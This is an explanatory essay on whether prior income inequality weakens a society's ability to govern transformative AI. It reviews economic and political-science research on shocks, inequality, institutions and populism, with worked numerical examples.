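# Does pre-existing inequality shape a society's capacity to govern transformative AI?

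## The question and the terms it needs

Economists and political scientists have long studied whether inequality makes societies cope worse with large economic shocks. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). If a society is already unequal when AI begins to remake its economy, will it be worse at making rules for AI, enforcing them, winning consent for them and agreeing on them with other countries? The question is pressing because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, now do skilled work that would take an expert a day or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the tasks, in hours of expert labour, that each leading agent completes half the time. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, or two working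 days. Those tasks come mostly from software and are tidier than ordinary work, so the figure does not mean that an agent can replace an engineer for two days. Meanwhile, governments are writing their first rules for frontier AI, the most capable current systems.

### Transformative AI and the capacity to govern it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed three ways for AI to qualify. It could do, unaided, the work of the scientists who develop another technology that causes such a change. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016. Or it could cause such a change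 directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. The definition is demanding, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI more strictly still, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Wages would then shrink as a source of income. Everyone has some labour to sell, but a few people own most capital and even fewer own AI services, so inequality would rise by default. The question here concerns the inequality a society has *before* AI arrives, so any inequality that AI later creates counts as part of the shock.

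Governing capacity is a society's ability to decide on rules in time, enforce them, have people accept them, and agree on them with other states. For example, a society may want a rule requiring developers to let outside experts test a powerful system before release. It decides too late if its legislature is still arguing when the systems are in wide use, or passes a rule that fits the systems of three years earlier. It fails to enforce the rule if the regulator lacks the staff or access to catch a developer who skips the test. It fails to win acceptance if much of the public or the industry evades the rule, or if many voters back a party that promises to scrap it. It fails to reach agreement if rival states cannot settle on a common test, or if one of them signs and then withdraws after its next election.

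A society can do well on some of these and badly on others. A government that answers to no voters might decide within weeks but issue inspection reports that no other state believes. Capacity is also different from having good rules. Elite capture, in which the wealthy or the regulated industry get rules that suit themselves, can occur alongside prompt decisions and strict enforcement.

### Measuring inequality

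The usual measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes equal) to 100 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between two people's incomes, divided by twice the average income. Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, which makes 200 in all and 40 on average. The gaps between the ten possible pairs add up to 400. Counting every pair in both directions, and each person once against himself, gives 25 pairings with a total gap of 800, or 32 on average. Divide 32 by 80 and the result is 0.40, a Gini of 40. (Among only five people the ceiling is 80; it approaches 100 as the population grows.)

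If the five instead earn 5, 5, 50, 65 and 75, the total is still 200, the gaps still add up to 400, and the Gini is still 40. But in the earlier society one person takes half of all income and the other four have fairly similar incomes, while in this one three people are comfortable and the other two share a twentieth of the income. Someone who thinks the rich buy political influence should worry more about the earlier society, while someone who thinks a comfortable majority will refuse to help the losers from a shock should worry more about this one.

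Researchers therefore also use top income shares, such as the share of all income that goes to the richest 1 percent, and wealth shares, the share of all property net of debts that the richest hold. Wealth needs its own measure because two people on the same salary look identical in the income figures even if one of them owns a large stake in an AI company, and AI could greatly widen the gap between them. A Gini can count income before or after taxes and benefits. Only the after-tax figure reflects compensation, meaning the transfers, retraining or regional aid that a government gives to those who lose from a shock, and it includes only the part that people receive as income.

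### Trust, polarization, populism and legitimacy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, defines trust as the belief that another person or an institution will behave as well as one expects. In *Trust and social capital*, Algan separates trust between individuals from trust in institutions. Social trust is the belief that one can trust most other people. Institutional trust is confidence in parliaments, courts, governments and other public bodies, which a person may lack even if she trusts most other people.

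The OECD measures institutional trust by asking people how far they trust each institution on a scale from 0 to 10. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports the results from 33 member countries, surveyed mostly in the autumn of 2025. On average, 40 percent of people gave their national government a 6 or more and 43 percent gave it a 4 or less. The police, the courts and the armed forces scored highest, so a country's "institutional trust" depends a good deal on which institutions are counted. Trust bears directly on governing capacity because, according to the OECD, a trusted government can get people to go along with its policies with less enforcement.

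Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those who make the rules have the right to make them. It can survive distrust. For example, a voter may think the government incompetent and still obey its laws because it won the election. Two survey results come close to measuring legitimacy, but they measure beliefs about influence, and a citizen without influence may still accept the rules. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that 31 percent believe people like them have a say in what the government does. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* reports that 39 percent think a policy would probably change if most people opposed it.

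Polarization has two meanings. Ideological polarization means that parties or voters move further apart on policy. Affective polarization means that supporters of rival parties come to dislike each other more, whatever their policy differences. Two parties could hold nearly the same view of AI regulation and still block each other's bills because they dislike each other. Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, on the left or the right. Researchers can count populist votes by district, so these votes are a convenient indicator of backlash. They are a poor indicator of governing capacity, because a populist government might regulate AI companies quickly, slowly or not at all.

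### The equation

The whole inquiry fits on one line:

*outcome = a × shock + b × inequality + c × (shock × inequality)*

The outcome might be the populist vote, or the number of months a legislature needs to pass a rule. The number *a* is the effect of the shock when inequality is zero on its scale, and *b* is the effect of inequality when there is no shock. The number *c* is amplification, the amount by which the effect of the shock grows with each one-point rise in inequality. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) shows how to read such a formula. Collecting the terms that contain the shock gives its effect as *a + c × inequality*. If the same shock hits two countries 20 Gini points apart, *a* cancels out and the two effects differ by 20 × *c*.

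So a study can prove that shocks cause backlash without addressing the question. In a hypothetical example, the outcome is the populist vote, in percentage points above its level in an equal society without a shock. The equal society has a Gini of 25 and the unequal one has a Gini of 45. Inequality is measured in Gini points above 25, *a* is 8 and *b* is 0.2.

| | No shock | Shock | Added by the shock |
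|---|---|---|---|
| Equal society | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Unequal society, *c* = 0 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Unequal society, *c* = 0.3 | 4 | 18 | 14 |

In the middle row, the shock adds 8 points to the populist vote in both societies. The unequal society ends up with the larger vote only because it started 4 points higher, so a journalist who visited both countries after the shock might well conclude, wrongly, that inequality had made the backlash worse. Inequality amplifies the shock's effect only in the bottom row.

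Most research estimates either *a* (studies of imports and robots) or *b* (studies of inequality and trust). The number *b* is relevant, since a country that governs everything badly will presumably govern AI badly too, but it describes a weakness that would exist without AI. The particular fear about AI, that a great shock will break unequal societies and spare equal ones, is a claim about *c*.

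Even a solid estimate of *c* may not show what causes it. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, imagines an experiment that trains civil servants in randomly chosen towns and improves public services most in towns with many civil servants per head. Because the number of civil servants was not randomly assigned, some other difference between the towns may explain the larger improvement. Unequal countries likewise tend to differ from equal ones in their welfare states, unions and courts. If one of these differences explains *c*, cutting the Gini before AI arrives would not help.

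Another difficulty is that the formula gives an answer even for combinations of shock and inequality that have never occurred. Liu and colleagues warn that no data support such answers, which rest only on the assumed straight line. An AI transition on the scale of the industrial revolution would be a much larger shock than the imports and robots of recent decades.

### Measuring a shock

Even *a* is hard to estimate, because a shock that hits a whole country at once is a single case. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson avoided this problem for the China trade shock, the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on industrial regions elsewhere. They compared local labour markets within the United States, which were exposed to the shock to very different degrees because they produced different goods.

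Economists call the size of the shock to a town its exposure. Suppose that over a decade Chinese imports rise by $10,000 for every American worker in the furniture industry and by $20,000 for every worker in the toy industry. A town with 10 percent of its workers in furniture and 5 percent in toys has an exposure of $1,000 plus $1,000, or $2,000 per worker. A town with 2 percent in furniture and none in toys has an exposure of $200. In practice, exposure depended more on which goods a place made than on how much manufacturing it had, since the overall share of jobs in manufacturing explained only about a quarter of the variation. This is called a shift-share measure, and studies of robots use the same method, with the spread of robots in place of imports. Economists use local job shares from before the shock because a town whose furniture plants had already closed would otherwise seem to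 have had little exposure.

A correlation between exposure and job losses does not show that imports caused the losses. Furniture imports might surge because American furniture makers were failing for other reasons, in which case the town would have lost its jobs with or without China. An instrumental variable helps to rule this out. It is a third quantity that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese imports, industry by industry, in eight other rich countries. Trouble at a plant in North Carolina does not lead those countries to buy more Chinese chairs, but cheaper production in China leads everyone to buy more. The method first predicts each American region's exposure from what the other countries imported, then relates job losses to the predicted part alone. Between 2000 and 2007, by this method, a region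 at the 75th percentile of exposure lost 4.5 percent more of its manufacturing jobs than a region at the 25th.

The instrument fails if it is linked to the outcome by a second route, for instance if a new machine destroyed furniture jobs in all the rich countries while imports happened to be rising. According to Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel's *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (2024), a convincing study needs many industries, import growth that is spread across them more or less at random, and a comparison between places with the same total share of factory jobs, because factory towns were also declining for other reasons. Political scientists have often been lax about this. In *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026), an unfinished manuscript that his advisers posted after his death, Park found that only about half of the articles since 2021 cite either of the two standard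 justifications, and many of those cite it without arguing for it. When he reworked a well-known study of Chinese imports and European elections with corrected procedures, the results were no longer statistically significant.

A researcher can get from *a* to *c* by multiplying exposure by a trait each region had beforehand. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in the online appendix to their guide, use the share of college graduates as an example, and a local Gini coefficient could be used instead. This would show whether unequal regions react more angrily to a shock, but much less about governing, because all the regions of a country share one national legislature, one set of regulators and one foreign ministry. Studying governing requires comparing countries, and only a few dozen have good data.

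## The view that unequal societies handle shocks badly

The best-known cross-country comparison on this point covers 92 countries. Because data on governing are scarce, it uses economic growth, which nearly every country records. Rodrik (1997), in *Globalization, Social Conflict and Economic Growth*, set out the puzzle behind the comparison. Income per head grew by 3 percent a year or more in some 50 countries between 1960 and 1975, but in only nine of them between 1975 and 1989 (seven in East and Southeast Asia, plus Botswana and Malta). Gabon grew fastest before 1975, at 7.9 percent a year, then shrank by 3.4 percent a year.

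In the 1970s, oil prices soared, other commodity prices swung wildly, and many countries' exports paid for fewer imports than before. But the size of these shocks does not explain which countries recovered. Dani Rodrik, a development economist then at Harvard, compared 18 developing countries at the time of the 1982 debt crisis, using other economists' classification of them. A large external shock had hit three of the eight countries that got into serious trouble and three of the seven that stayed out of it. Government policy separated the two groups. All eight troubled countries had failed to bring spending, taxes and credit into line with what they could now afford, while the seven untroubled ones had done so. Rodrik wanted to know why some governments could do this promptly while others could not.

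### Korea, Turkey and Brazil

Higher oil prices hit South Korea hardest, because trade made up a much larger share of its economy than of Turkey's or Brazil's. When the country developed a balance-of-payments gap in 1980, the government devalued the currency, tightened credit and started an energy-saving programme. South Korea had one year of recession and moderate inflation. Its income per head grew by 7 percent a year from 1975 to 1989, slightly faster than before the shock.

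In Turkey, a government that Rodrik calls populist borrowed abroad to cover the gap. Foreign banks stopped lending in 1977 and 1978, but the government still delayed adjusting, and inflation rose sharply. In 1980 Turkey brought its accounts into rough order by shifting income from farmers and workers to the state, which military rule from 1980 to 1983 made much easier. Real wages then recovered and collapsed in cycles, and inflation stayed high. In Rodrik's view, the settlement could not last because particular groups had paid for it.

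Brazil had tied wages and prices to past inflation, so no group's income could easily fall relative to another's. Any attempt to cool the economy therefore reduced output a lot, and governments tried it only half-heartedly. Inflation rose from 50 percent a year to 100 percent in 1979, 200 percent in 1983, 400 percent in 1987 and more than 2,000 percent in 1990. It came down only with the currency reform of 1994.

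Incomes were far more unequal in Brazil than in South Korea, which fits the view, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Rodrik describes the Korean adjustment as "swift and somehow non-politicized". South Korea spent 1980 under martial law, which helps explain why the adjustment was not politicized. The military also cleared the way for adjustment in Turkey. These three cases suggest a mechanism but cannot establish it.

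### The formula

Rodrik condensed the idea into one line:

*fall in growth = external shock × (latent social conflict ÷ institutions of conflict management)*

Latent social conflict is the depth of a society's existing divisions. Rodrik measured it by income inequality, ethnic and linguistic fragmentation, or distrust. Institutions of conflict management are the bodies and rules that settle who bears the losses from a shock without open conflict, such as elections, courts, an honest civil service and social insurance.

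In the model behind this view, two groups share 100 equally until a shock cuts the total to 80. If both accept 40, nothing more is lost. If one insists on its old 50 and the other gives way, they get 50 and 30. If both insist, their conflict destroys part of the 80 through strikes, inflation and postponed decisions. Strong institutions make it unlikely that a group will gain by insisting on 50, so both accept 40. According to *Social Conflict and Resilience in the Face of Economic Shocks* (Lai, 2016), a master's essay that restates and tests the model, the depth of social division decides the outcome when institutions are of middling strength.

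Some invented numbers show how the formula works. The shock is the same in every row.

| | Shock | Conflict | Institutions | Fall in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 point |
| Country B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 points |
| Country B with stronger institutions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 points |

Country B loses six times as much as country A from the same shock. Better courts, elections and social insurance would cut country B's loss to 2 points even if its divisions stayed the same.

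In the general equation, Rodrik's formula sets *a* and *b* to zero and keeps only *c*. It implies that a society without divisions loses nothing from a shock, and that a divided society loses nothing without a shock. The formula therefore assumes that divisions amplify shocks, and a regression that uses the whole product as a single variable cannot test that assumption.

### What the regressions found

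Rodrik related the change in each country's growth between 1960–75 and 1975–89 to an index that multiplies three things: the external shock, ethnic and linguistic fragmentation, and the lack of democracy. The shock is the volatility of a country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports), scaled by how much the country trades. Across 92 countries, with controls for region and earlier growth, an index one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a country from the average) was associated with growth 1.2 percentage points lower. A drop of that size, from 3 percent a year to 1.8 percent, lengthens the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to about 39. The pattern also held within Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Openness to trade, government spending and foreign debt just before the collapse added almost nothing to the explanation.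 Rodrik concluded that the severity of the shocks was "distinctly secondary".

This headline result does not involve income inequality. Rodrik included it in another version of the index, which replaces ethnic fragmentation with income inequality in the 1970s and democracy with ratings of the quality of government. A score one standard deviation higher on that index was associated with growth 0.7 percentage points lower.

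The government ratings have two weaknesses. They come from the 1980s, after many of the collapses, and they rest partly on the judgement of analysts, who may well mark down a government whose economy has just failed. Gaviria, Panizza and colleagues raised both objections in *Political Institutions and Growth Collapses*, first circulated in 2000, and tried a measure without these faults, the strength of the legislature's check on the executive in 1970–75. Countries with stronger checks still did better, but by much less. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a little over half a point more growth, compared with 1.5 points for the original ratings.

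Their other objection is to multiplying the factors together. If fragmentation alone is associated with slowing growth, then fragmentation multiplied by almost anything will be too. To test this, Gaviria and colleagues kept two of the three factors, replaced the third with a random number between 0 and 10, and ran the regression 10,000 times. They did this for seven pairs of factors. The index was still highly significant for six of them, including every pair that contained fragmentation. Because the index performs well even when random numbers replace the measure of a country's institutions, it is poor evidence that shocks, divisions and institutions interact.

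In the published article, *Where Did All the Growth Go?*, Rodrik (1999) also entered the components separately in one regression. Gaviria and colleagues reproduced that result for 87 countries and think it supports him better than the index does. Fragmentation and weak institutions were each associated with a sharper slowdown, while terms-of-trade shocks had only a weak link to it. But the regression has no term for the product of shock and division. It shows that divided countries slowed more after 1975 whether their own shock was large or small. The worldwide turmoil may have done more harm in divided countries, as Rodrik believes, or something else may have gone wrong in them during the same years. Estimating *c* requires a regression that includes the shock, the division and their product, and neither the index regression nor this one has all three.

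Lai tested the hypothesis on later crises, with mixed results. Among countries whose growth collapsed between 2004 and 2010, mostly in the global financial crisis, ethnic fragmentation predicted how badly growth suffered, but the Gini coefficient did not. An index that multiplied rises in American interest rates, the Gini and the lack of democracy was significant, but the interest-rate rises harmed growth by themselves in the same data, so this index has the same defect as Rodrik's. Lai also studied 394 collapses between 1964 and 2011, comparing each country with itself at other times. When he tested each of four inequality measures alone, only one mattered. When he controlled for foreign debt and a few other conditions, which left 135 to 144 cases, both measures of inequality from the years *before* the collapse were associated with a worse recovery. Those are the right measures for a question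 about prior inequality, so the finding supports the view, but it deserves little weight because it depends on the controls. In the 1964 to 2011 data, Lai did not find that democratic institutions softened the effect of social conflict.

The outcome in all of these studies is growth. Rodrik attributes the lost growth to slow adjustment by governments, so growth is at best an indirect sign of how well a country governed itself through the shock.

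### Why each side waits for the other

Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained the delay without assuming that anyone is foolish. Their clearest case is France after the First World War, where politicians agreed that the budget deficit had to go but disagreed about who should pay. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed a 20 percent rise in everyone's income tax. The Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, the Socialists wanted a levy on capital, and together they blocked it. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Parliament passed a conservative tax bill in March 1924, but a left-wing coalition won that spring's election and quarrelled over the capital levy. Raymond Poincaré ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme much like his own of 1924, which raised taxes on goods and on the lower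 middle class and cut them for the richest. After two more years of instability, the losers accepted roughly what they had refused in 1924.

Alesina and Drazen model this as a war of attrition, a contest won by outlasting the other side. Two groups face a deficit, which the government covers by borrowing and by damaging means such as inflation until one group concedes and takes on the larger share of a new tax. Each group knows how much the instability hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other, so each has a reason to hold out in case the other concedes first. A group concedes when the harm from waiting a little longer equals the gain from winning multiplied by the chance that its rival concedes in that time. If both groups knew which of them suffered more, that group would know it was going to lose and would concede at once, so the delay depends on their uncertainty.

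Suppose that closing the deficit takes 100 a year in new taxes, permanently, and that the interest rate is 5 percent, so saving 1 a year forever is worth 20 today. The group that gives in will pay 80 a year and the other group 20. Winning therefore saves 60 a year, which is worth 1,200 today. Another year of waiting costs the farmers 30, after subtracting the tax they avoid by not giving in. They will hold out as long as they think there is more than a 2.5 percent chance (30 divided by 1,200) that the city workers will give in within the year.

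If the loser pays only 60 and the winner 40, winning saves 20 a year, worth 400. Waiting now costs the farmers 50 a year instead of 30, because the tax they avoid by waiting is 20 lower. They concede once the yearly chance that the other group will concede falls below 50 in 400, or 12.5 percent. With an even split, winning saves nothing, so both groups agree immediately.

Alesina and Drazen's main result is that the more unequally the burden is split, the longer the expected delay. They take the split as given and treat it as a rough sign of how polarized a society is. Their result on unequal incomes is ambiguous. A wider income gap may make it obvious which group will give in first, and then there is no delay. But if the groups cannot observe each other's incomes, and instability hurts the poor far more than the rich, then under certain conditions a wider income gap lengthens the delay.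 The poorer group then loses, because the rich can hold out longer.

The model therefore supports the pessimistic view of unequal societies only if those societies also divide the cost of reform unequally. That is plausible, since wealthy groups can afford to wait and to lobby, but it is a separate claim. In support, Alesina and Drazen cite a study in which countries with more unequal incomes had to reschedule their foreign debts more often, but they concede that it has no direct bearing on the timing of reform.

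Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the war-of-attrition model on data from a large number of countries. Governments were more likely to stabilize in a crisis, soon after taking office, when one party held both the presidency and a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. None of these conditions is a measure of inequality. The finding about constraints also seems to conflict with that of Gaviria and colleagues, who found that countries with *more* checks on the executive recovered better. The two findings can both be true because a leader whom nobody can block acts sooner, while a policy that many groups have had to accept is more likely to survive, unlike Turkey's 1980 settlement. Checks on the executive may therefore affect governing capacity in two ways, by slowing rule-making and by helping rules gain acceptance.

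The mechanism applies easily to AI. Suppose everyone in a legislature agrees that workers displaced by AI need support, but one side wants to fund it by taxing AI companies and the other by cutting existing benefits. Each side expects rising unemployment to force the other to give way, so nothing passes for several years. The delay would be longest where the losing side would have to pay for nearly all of the support.

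### The version for AI

In *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Stephanie Bell of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the economist Anton Korinek argue that AI could set off a cycle of this sort on a larger scale. They focus on income rather than deepfakes and misinformation, the usual worries about AI and democracy. If AI makes human labour less valuable and its gains go to a few people, inequality rises. High inequality gives the wealthy more political influence, encourages corruption and populism, and leaves the public discontented. A democracy weakened in this way is less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality rises again. Bell and Korinek call this a "vicious feedback loop of eroding democracy and rising inequality". A sudden shock, such as mass displacement of workers, could speed it up, and a society might settle into far wider income gaps with little voice for ordinary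 citizens.

The political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes have found that democracies with more unequal incomes are more likely to erode, which is evidence for one link in the loop. But the argument is mainly about inequality that AI creates. Prior inequality matters to the argument only if the loop runs faster in a society that is already unequal.

In another invented example, AI raises the Gini by 4 points in two countries. In the first, each extra point weakens redistribution enough to add another half point, so the rises of 4, 2, 1 and so on add up to 8. In the second, wealthy donors already dominate politics and each extra point adds another three quarters of a point, so the total is 16. The same shock raises inequality twice as much in the second country, which is amplification in the strict sense. If the feedback were half a point in both countries, inequality would still feed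 on itself, but *c* would be zero. If each extra point in a country added another full point, the rises would never shrink, and inequality would climb until something outside the loop stopped it.

Bell and Korinek want to interrupt the loop at two points. To hold down inequality, they want governments to steer AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them, strengthen unions and stop taxing employment more heavily than machines. To protect democracy, they suggest public campaign finance, limits on the movement of staff between government and industry, and budgets that citizens help to decide. These reforms need a working legislature, so their argument suggests that countries should pass them early.

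Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stress the role of power in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who has gained from new technology over the past thousand years. In their account, a new machine can raise output for decades without raising wages. Workers share in the gains when employers use technology to give them new tasks instead of only replacing them, and when unions, votes and public pressure give workers enough power to influence that choice. The English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 mostly had no vote and little other bargaining power. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, describes a similar pattern in the twentieth century. After the Second World War, automation created new tasks as well as removing old ones, unions were strong, and most people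 gained. In recent decades, a growing share of income has gone to the owners of capital. Timcke expects AI to widen the gap further, but by less if many small providers compete than if a few companies dominate.

Countervailing power differs from a low Gini. In 1997 Rodrik recommended a strong and broad trade union movement, along with honest courts and social insurance, as a way to contain conflict. In his formula, unions would count among the institutions in the denominator, while inequality is in the numerator. Two countries with the same Gini could then handle a shock quite differently, and a government that equalised incomes through transfers while unions declined might be no better prepared.

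The history may also be a poor guide to the future. Unions won their share largely because employers needed workers and a strike could shut a plant. If AI can do most of the work, strikes will threaten employers very little, and workers will have only the vote and public pressure. Bell and Korinek fear that rising inequality will weaken both.

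## The view that institutions or social status matter more than inequality

Votes and public pressure act through parties, parliaments and agencies, so some political scientists think the quality of these institutions matters more than income inequality in determining how well a society handles a shock. Others think voters react more to their group losing status than to losing money. If either view is right, a country could reduce income inequality before transformative AI arrives and still be little better prepared.

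### Able states at many levels of inequality

Torben Iversen and David Soskice make the most confident case for institutions in *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019). Since the Second World War, the rich democracies have stayed rich and democratic through the decline of manufacturing and the spread of computers, even though some are far more unequal than others. Iversen and Soskice argue that advanced firms need skilled workers, who cluster in particular places and do not readily leave. The firms therefore cannot easily move either, so national governments keep the power to tax and regulate them. Voters who hold skilled jobs, or hope that their children will, reward parties that manage the advanced economy well. Those parties invest in education and research, which produces more skilled voters.

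Inequality plays a modest role in this account. Iversen and Soskice contend that the middle class has largely protected its share of income after taxes and benefits, while the poor have lost ground. A government with middle-class support can still act. They trace populism to families who see no way into the advanced economy, and their main remedy is wider access to good education.

Carles Boix, in *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019), gives technology a larger role. He divides the past two centuries into three periods, each named after a place. In Manchester's factories, machines and cheap unskilled labour replaced craftsmen, inequality was extreme, and few workers could vote. In Detroit, the assembly line needed large numbers of semi-skilled workers, so their wages rose, incomes converged, and mass democracy and capitalism became compatible. In Silicon Valley, computers have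 taken over routine jobs, which has held down the wages of middle earners and helped populists.

The inequality view has trouble explaining the assembly line era. The industrial countries were very unequal when the assembly line arrived, but they became more equal and more democratic over the following decades. Two world wars also narrowed income gaps in that period, so the assembly line does not explain all of the change. Boix does not think that technology determines the outcome either. Today's democracies are much richer than Victorian Britain and already have welfare states and universal suffrage, so they have more ways to respond to technological change.

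The arguments in both books depend on firms needing workers. AI that did skilled work itself would make a firm less dependent on the place where its engineers live, which would weaken the government's hold on the firm. It would also weaken the interest that voters and firms share in more education. The good record since 1945 may therefore be weak evidence about a shock that makes skilled people less necessary.

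The institutional view overlaps with the inequality view, since Rodrik's formula divides social conflict by the strength of institutions. The two views differ on whether inequality still matters once institutions are strong, and comparing countries by inequality alone can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose a shock adds 4 points to the populist vote where institutions are strong and 12 points where they are weak, regardless of inequality. Eight of ten equal countries have strong institutions, but only two of ten unequal countries do. The average rise is 5.6 points in the equal countries and 10.4 in the unequal ones. A researcher comparing the two groups would estimate a large *c*, although narrowing the income gap would change nothing. Only the four exceptions (two equal countries with weak institutions and two unequal ones with strong institutions) would reveal the mistake.

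A study can also make the opposite mistake and miss part of the effect of inequality by comparing only countries with equally good institutions. If wealthy people in unequal countries use their influence to keep schools and regulators underfunded, weak institutions are one of the ways inequality does harm.

### Institutions and the speed of AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the institutional argument to AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think analysis should begin with this delay and then ask whether regulators could make trials faster. They regard existing institutions as a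 source of stability that needs serious reform. They also want to make resilience central to managing AI's risks, instead of relying mainly on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. None of their four main theses concerns the distribution of income.

A slow shock is easier to absorb than a fast one. Suppose AI eventually takes over a fifth of all jobs. If this happens over 20 years, AI takes over 1 percent of jobs a year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers could shrink most of the affected occupations without dismissing anyone. If it happens over four years, AI takes over 5 percent of jobs a year, and retirements would cover only half of those losses.

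Evidence that AI is adopted slowly comes largely from fields where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in these fields lags decades behind its invention. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A marketing department that adopts a writing assistant faces no comparable hurdle, so offices may not adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do.

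Other writers doubt that institutions can currently help. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks consistently through laws and cultural norms. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* cites a 2026 case in which the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled both for every customer. The article takes this as a sign that AI is outpacing the institutions that should govern it. The government did act quickly, but it lacked a precise way to restrict access, and a more equal income distribution would not obviously have given it one.

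### Threatened status and the 2016 election

The best-known evidence that status matters more than money comes from Donald Trump's 2016 victory. *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (Mutz, 2018) uses survey answers from just over 1,200 Americans who were asked the same questions in October 2012 and October 2016. Comparing each person's answers over time rules out false links caused by fixed traits such as upbringing.

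Mutz found no sign that people whose income fell or who lost a job moved towards the Republican candidate, as they should have if hardship had driven support for Trump. Such a move was instead associated with a rise in social dominance orientation (how far a person wants some groups to rank above others) and with a change in how close people felt to each candidate on trade, immigration and China. In 2012 the average voter placed herself and both candidates in the middle of the scale on trade. By 2016 she placed herself more than twice as far from the Democrat as from the Republican. Mutz estimates that the shift on trade raised the probability of a Republican vote by nearly 5 percentage points, and that the rise in social dominance orientation raised it by about 1.

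Mutz also used a separate survey of 3,214 people to study why voters without a college degree preferred Trump. On a scale comparing warmth towards the two candidates, they favoured him by 1.35 points more than graduates did. The gap fell to 0.99 when she controlled for economic circumstances, but to only 0.17 when she controlled for status threat instead.

These results depend on what counts as status. Mutz treated opposition to trade and fear of China as signs of threatened status. Morgan (2018), a sociologist who reanalysed her data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, objects that Trump presented both issues as matters of working-class jobs. He counted them as economic measures, along with views of the national economy. Allowing for the economic measures shrank the gap in support for Trump between white voters without a degree and white graduates from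 24.2 percentage points to 7.3. Adding attitudes to immigration, foreign involvement and terrorism shrank it to 1.0. Allowing instead for status threat alone, by his narrower definition, shrank it to 0.6. Morgan concluded that "the horse race is probably a tie".

He also doubted that the panel could support Mutz's conclusions. Only 51 people in it had switched parties, 25 from Obama to Trump and 26 from Romney to Clinton. A method that looks only at changes also misses people whose income was low and stayed low. Of the 55 voters with household incomes between $20,000 and $24,999 in 2012, 21 were in the same band four years later, and the method could not detect any frustration they may have felt.

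In Morgan's own models of the panel, economic interests explained 8.5 percent of the variation in how people's feelings about the candidates changed, and status explained 3.5 percent. But each figure comes almost entirely from one disputed question. Views of the national economy alone explain 7.9 percent, and views of immigration alone explain 3.1 percent. Mutz (2018), in *Response to Morgan*, answered that people's views of the economy follow their party and reverse almost immediately when the presidency changes hands. She added that opinions on trade depend on how people think trade affects the country and how they feel about foreigners, and hardly at all on their own jobs. Morgan had conceded that voters might be repeating their candidate's criticisms, but pointed out that they might equally be adopting the candidate's attitudes to hierarchy. Fiorina (2024) observes of the exchange that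 one scholar may treat as economic a variable that another treats as cultural.

Mutz and Morgan agree more than their titles suggest. By Morgan's figures, a change in household income explains 0.2 percent of the variation, and a change in whether someone was looking for work explains 0.1 percent. Personal hardship between 2012 and 2016 evidently swayed few people, but these figures don't measure what the factory closures of the previous decade had done before the panel began. Neither scholar measured how unequal a voter's surroundings were, so their exchange is about *a* and provides no direct evidence on *c*.

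### Cultural backlash in Europe

In Europe, the average vote share of populist parties rose from about 5.1 percent in the 1960s to 13.2 percent in the 2010s. *Trump, Brexit, and the rise of Populism* (Inglehart and Norris 2016) attributes this rise largely to a cultural backlash. It argues that postwar security made younger generations more liberal and cosmopolitan, and that older people, men, the religious and the less educated came to feel like strangers in their own countries. The paper tests this explanation against economic insecurity, using expert ratings to classify 268 parties in 31 countries and survey data on how Europeans voted between 2002 and 2014.

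The economic results were mixed. People who struggled to make ends meet, or who had been unemployed, were more likely to vote for populists. But support was strongest among small proprietors, not unskilled workers, and people who lived mainly on welfare benefits were less likely to vote populist. All five measures of cultural values consistently predicted populist voting. Norris and Inglehart expanded the argument into a book, *Cultural backlash* (2018).

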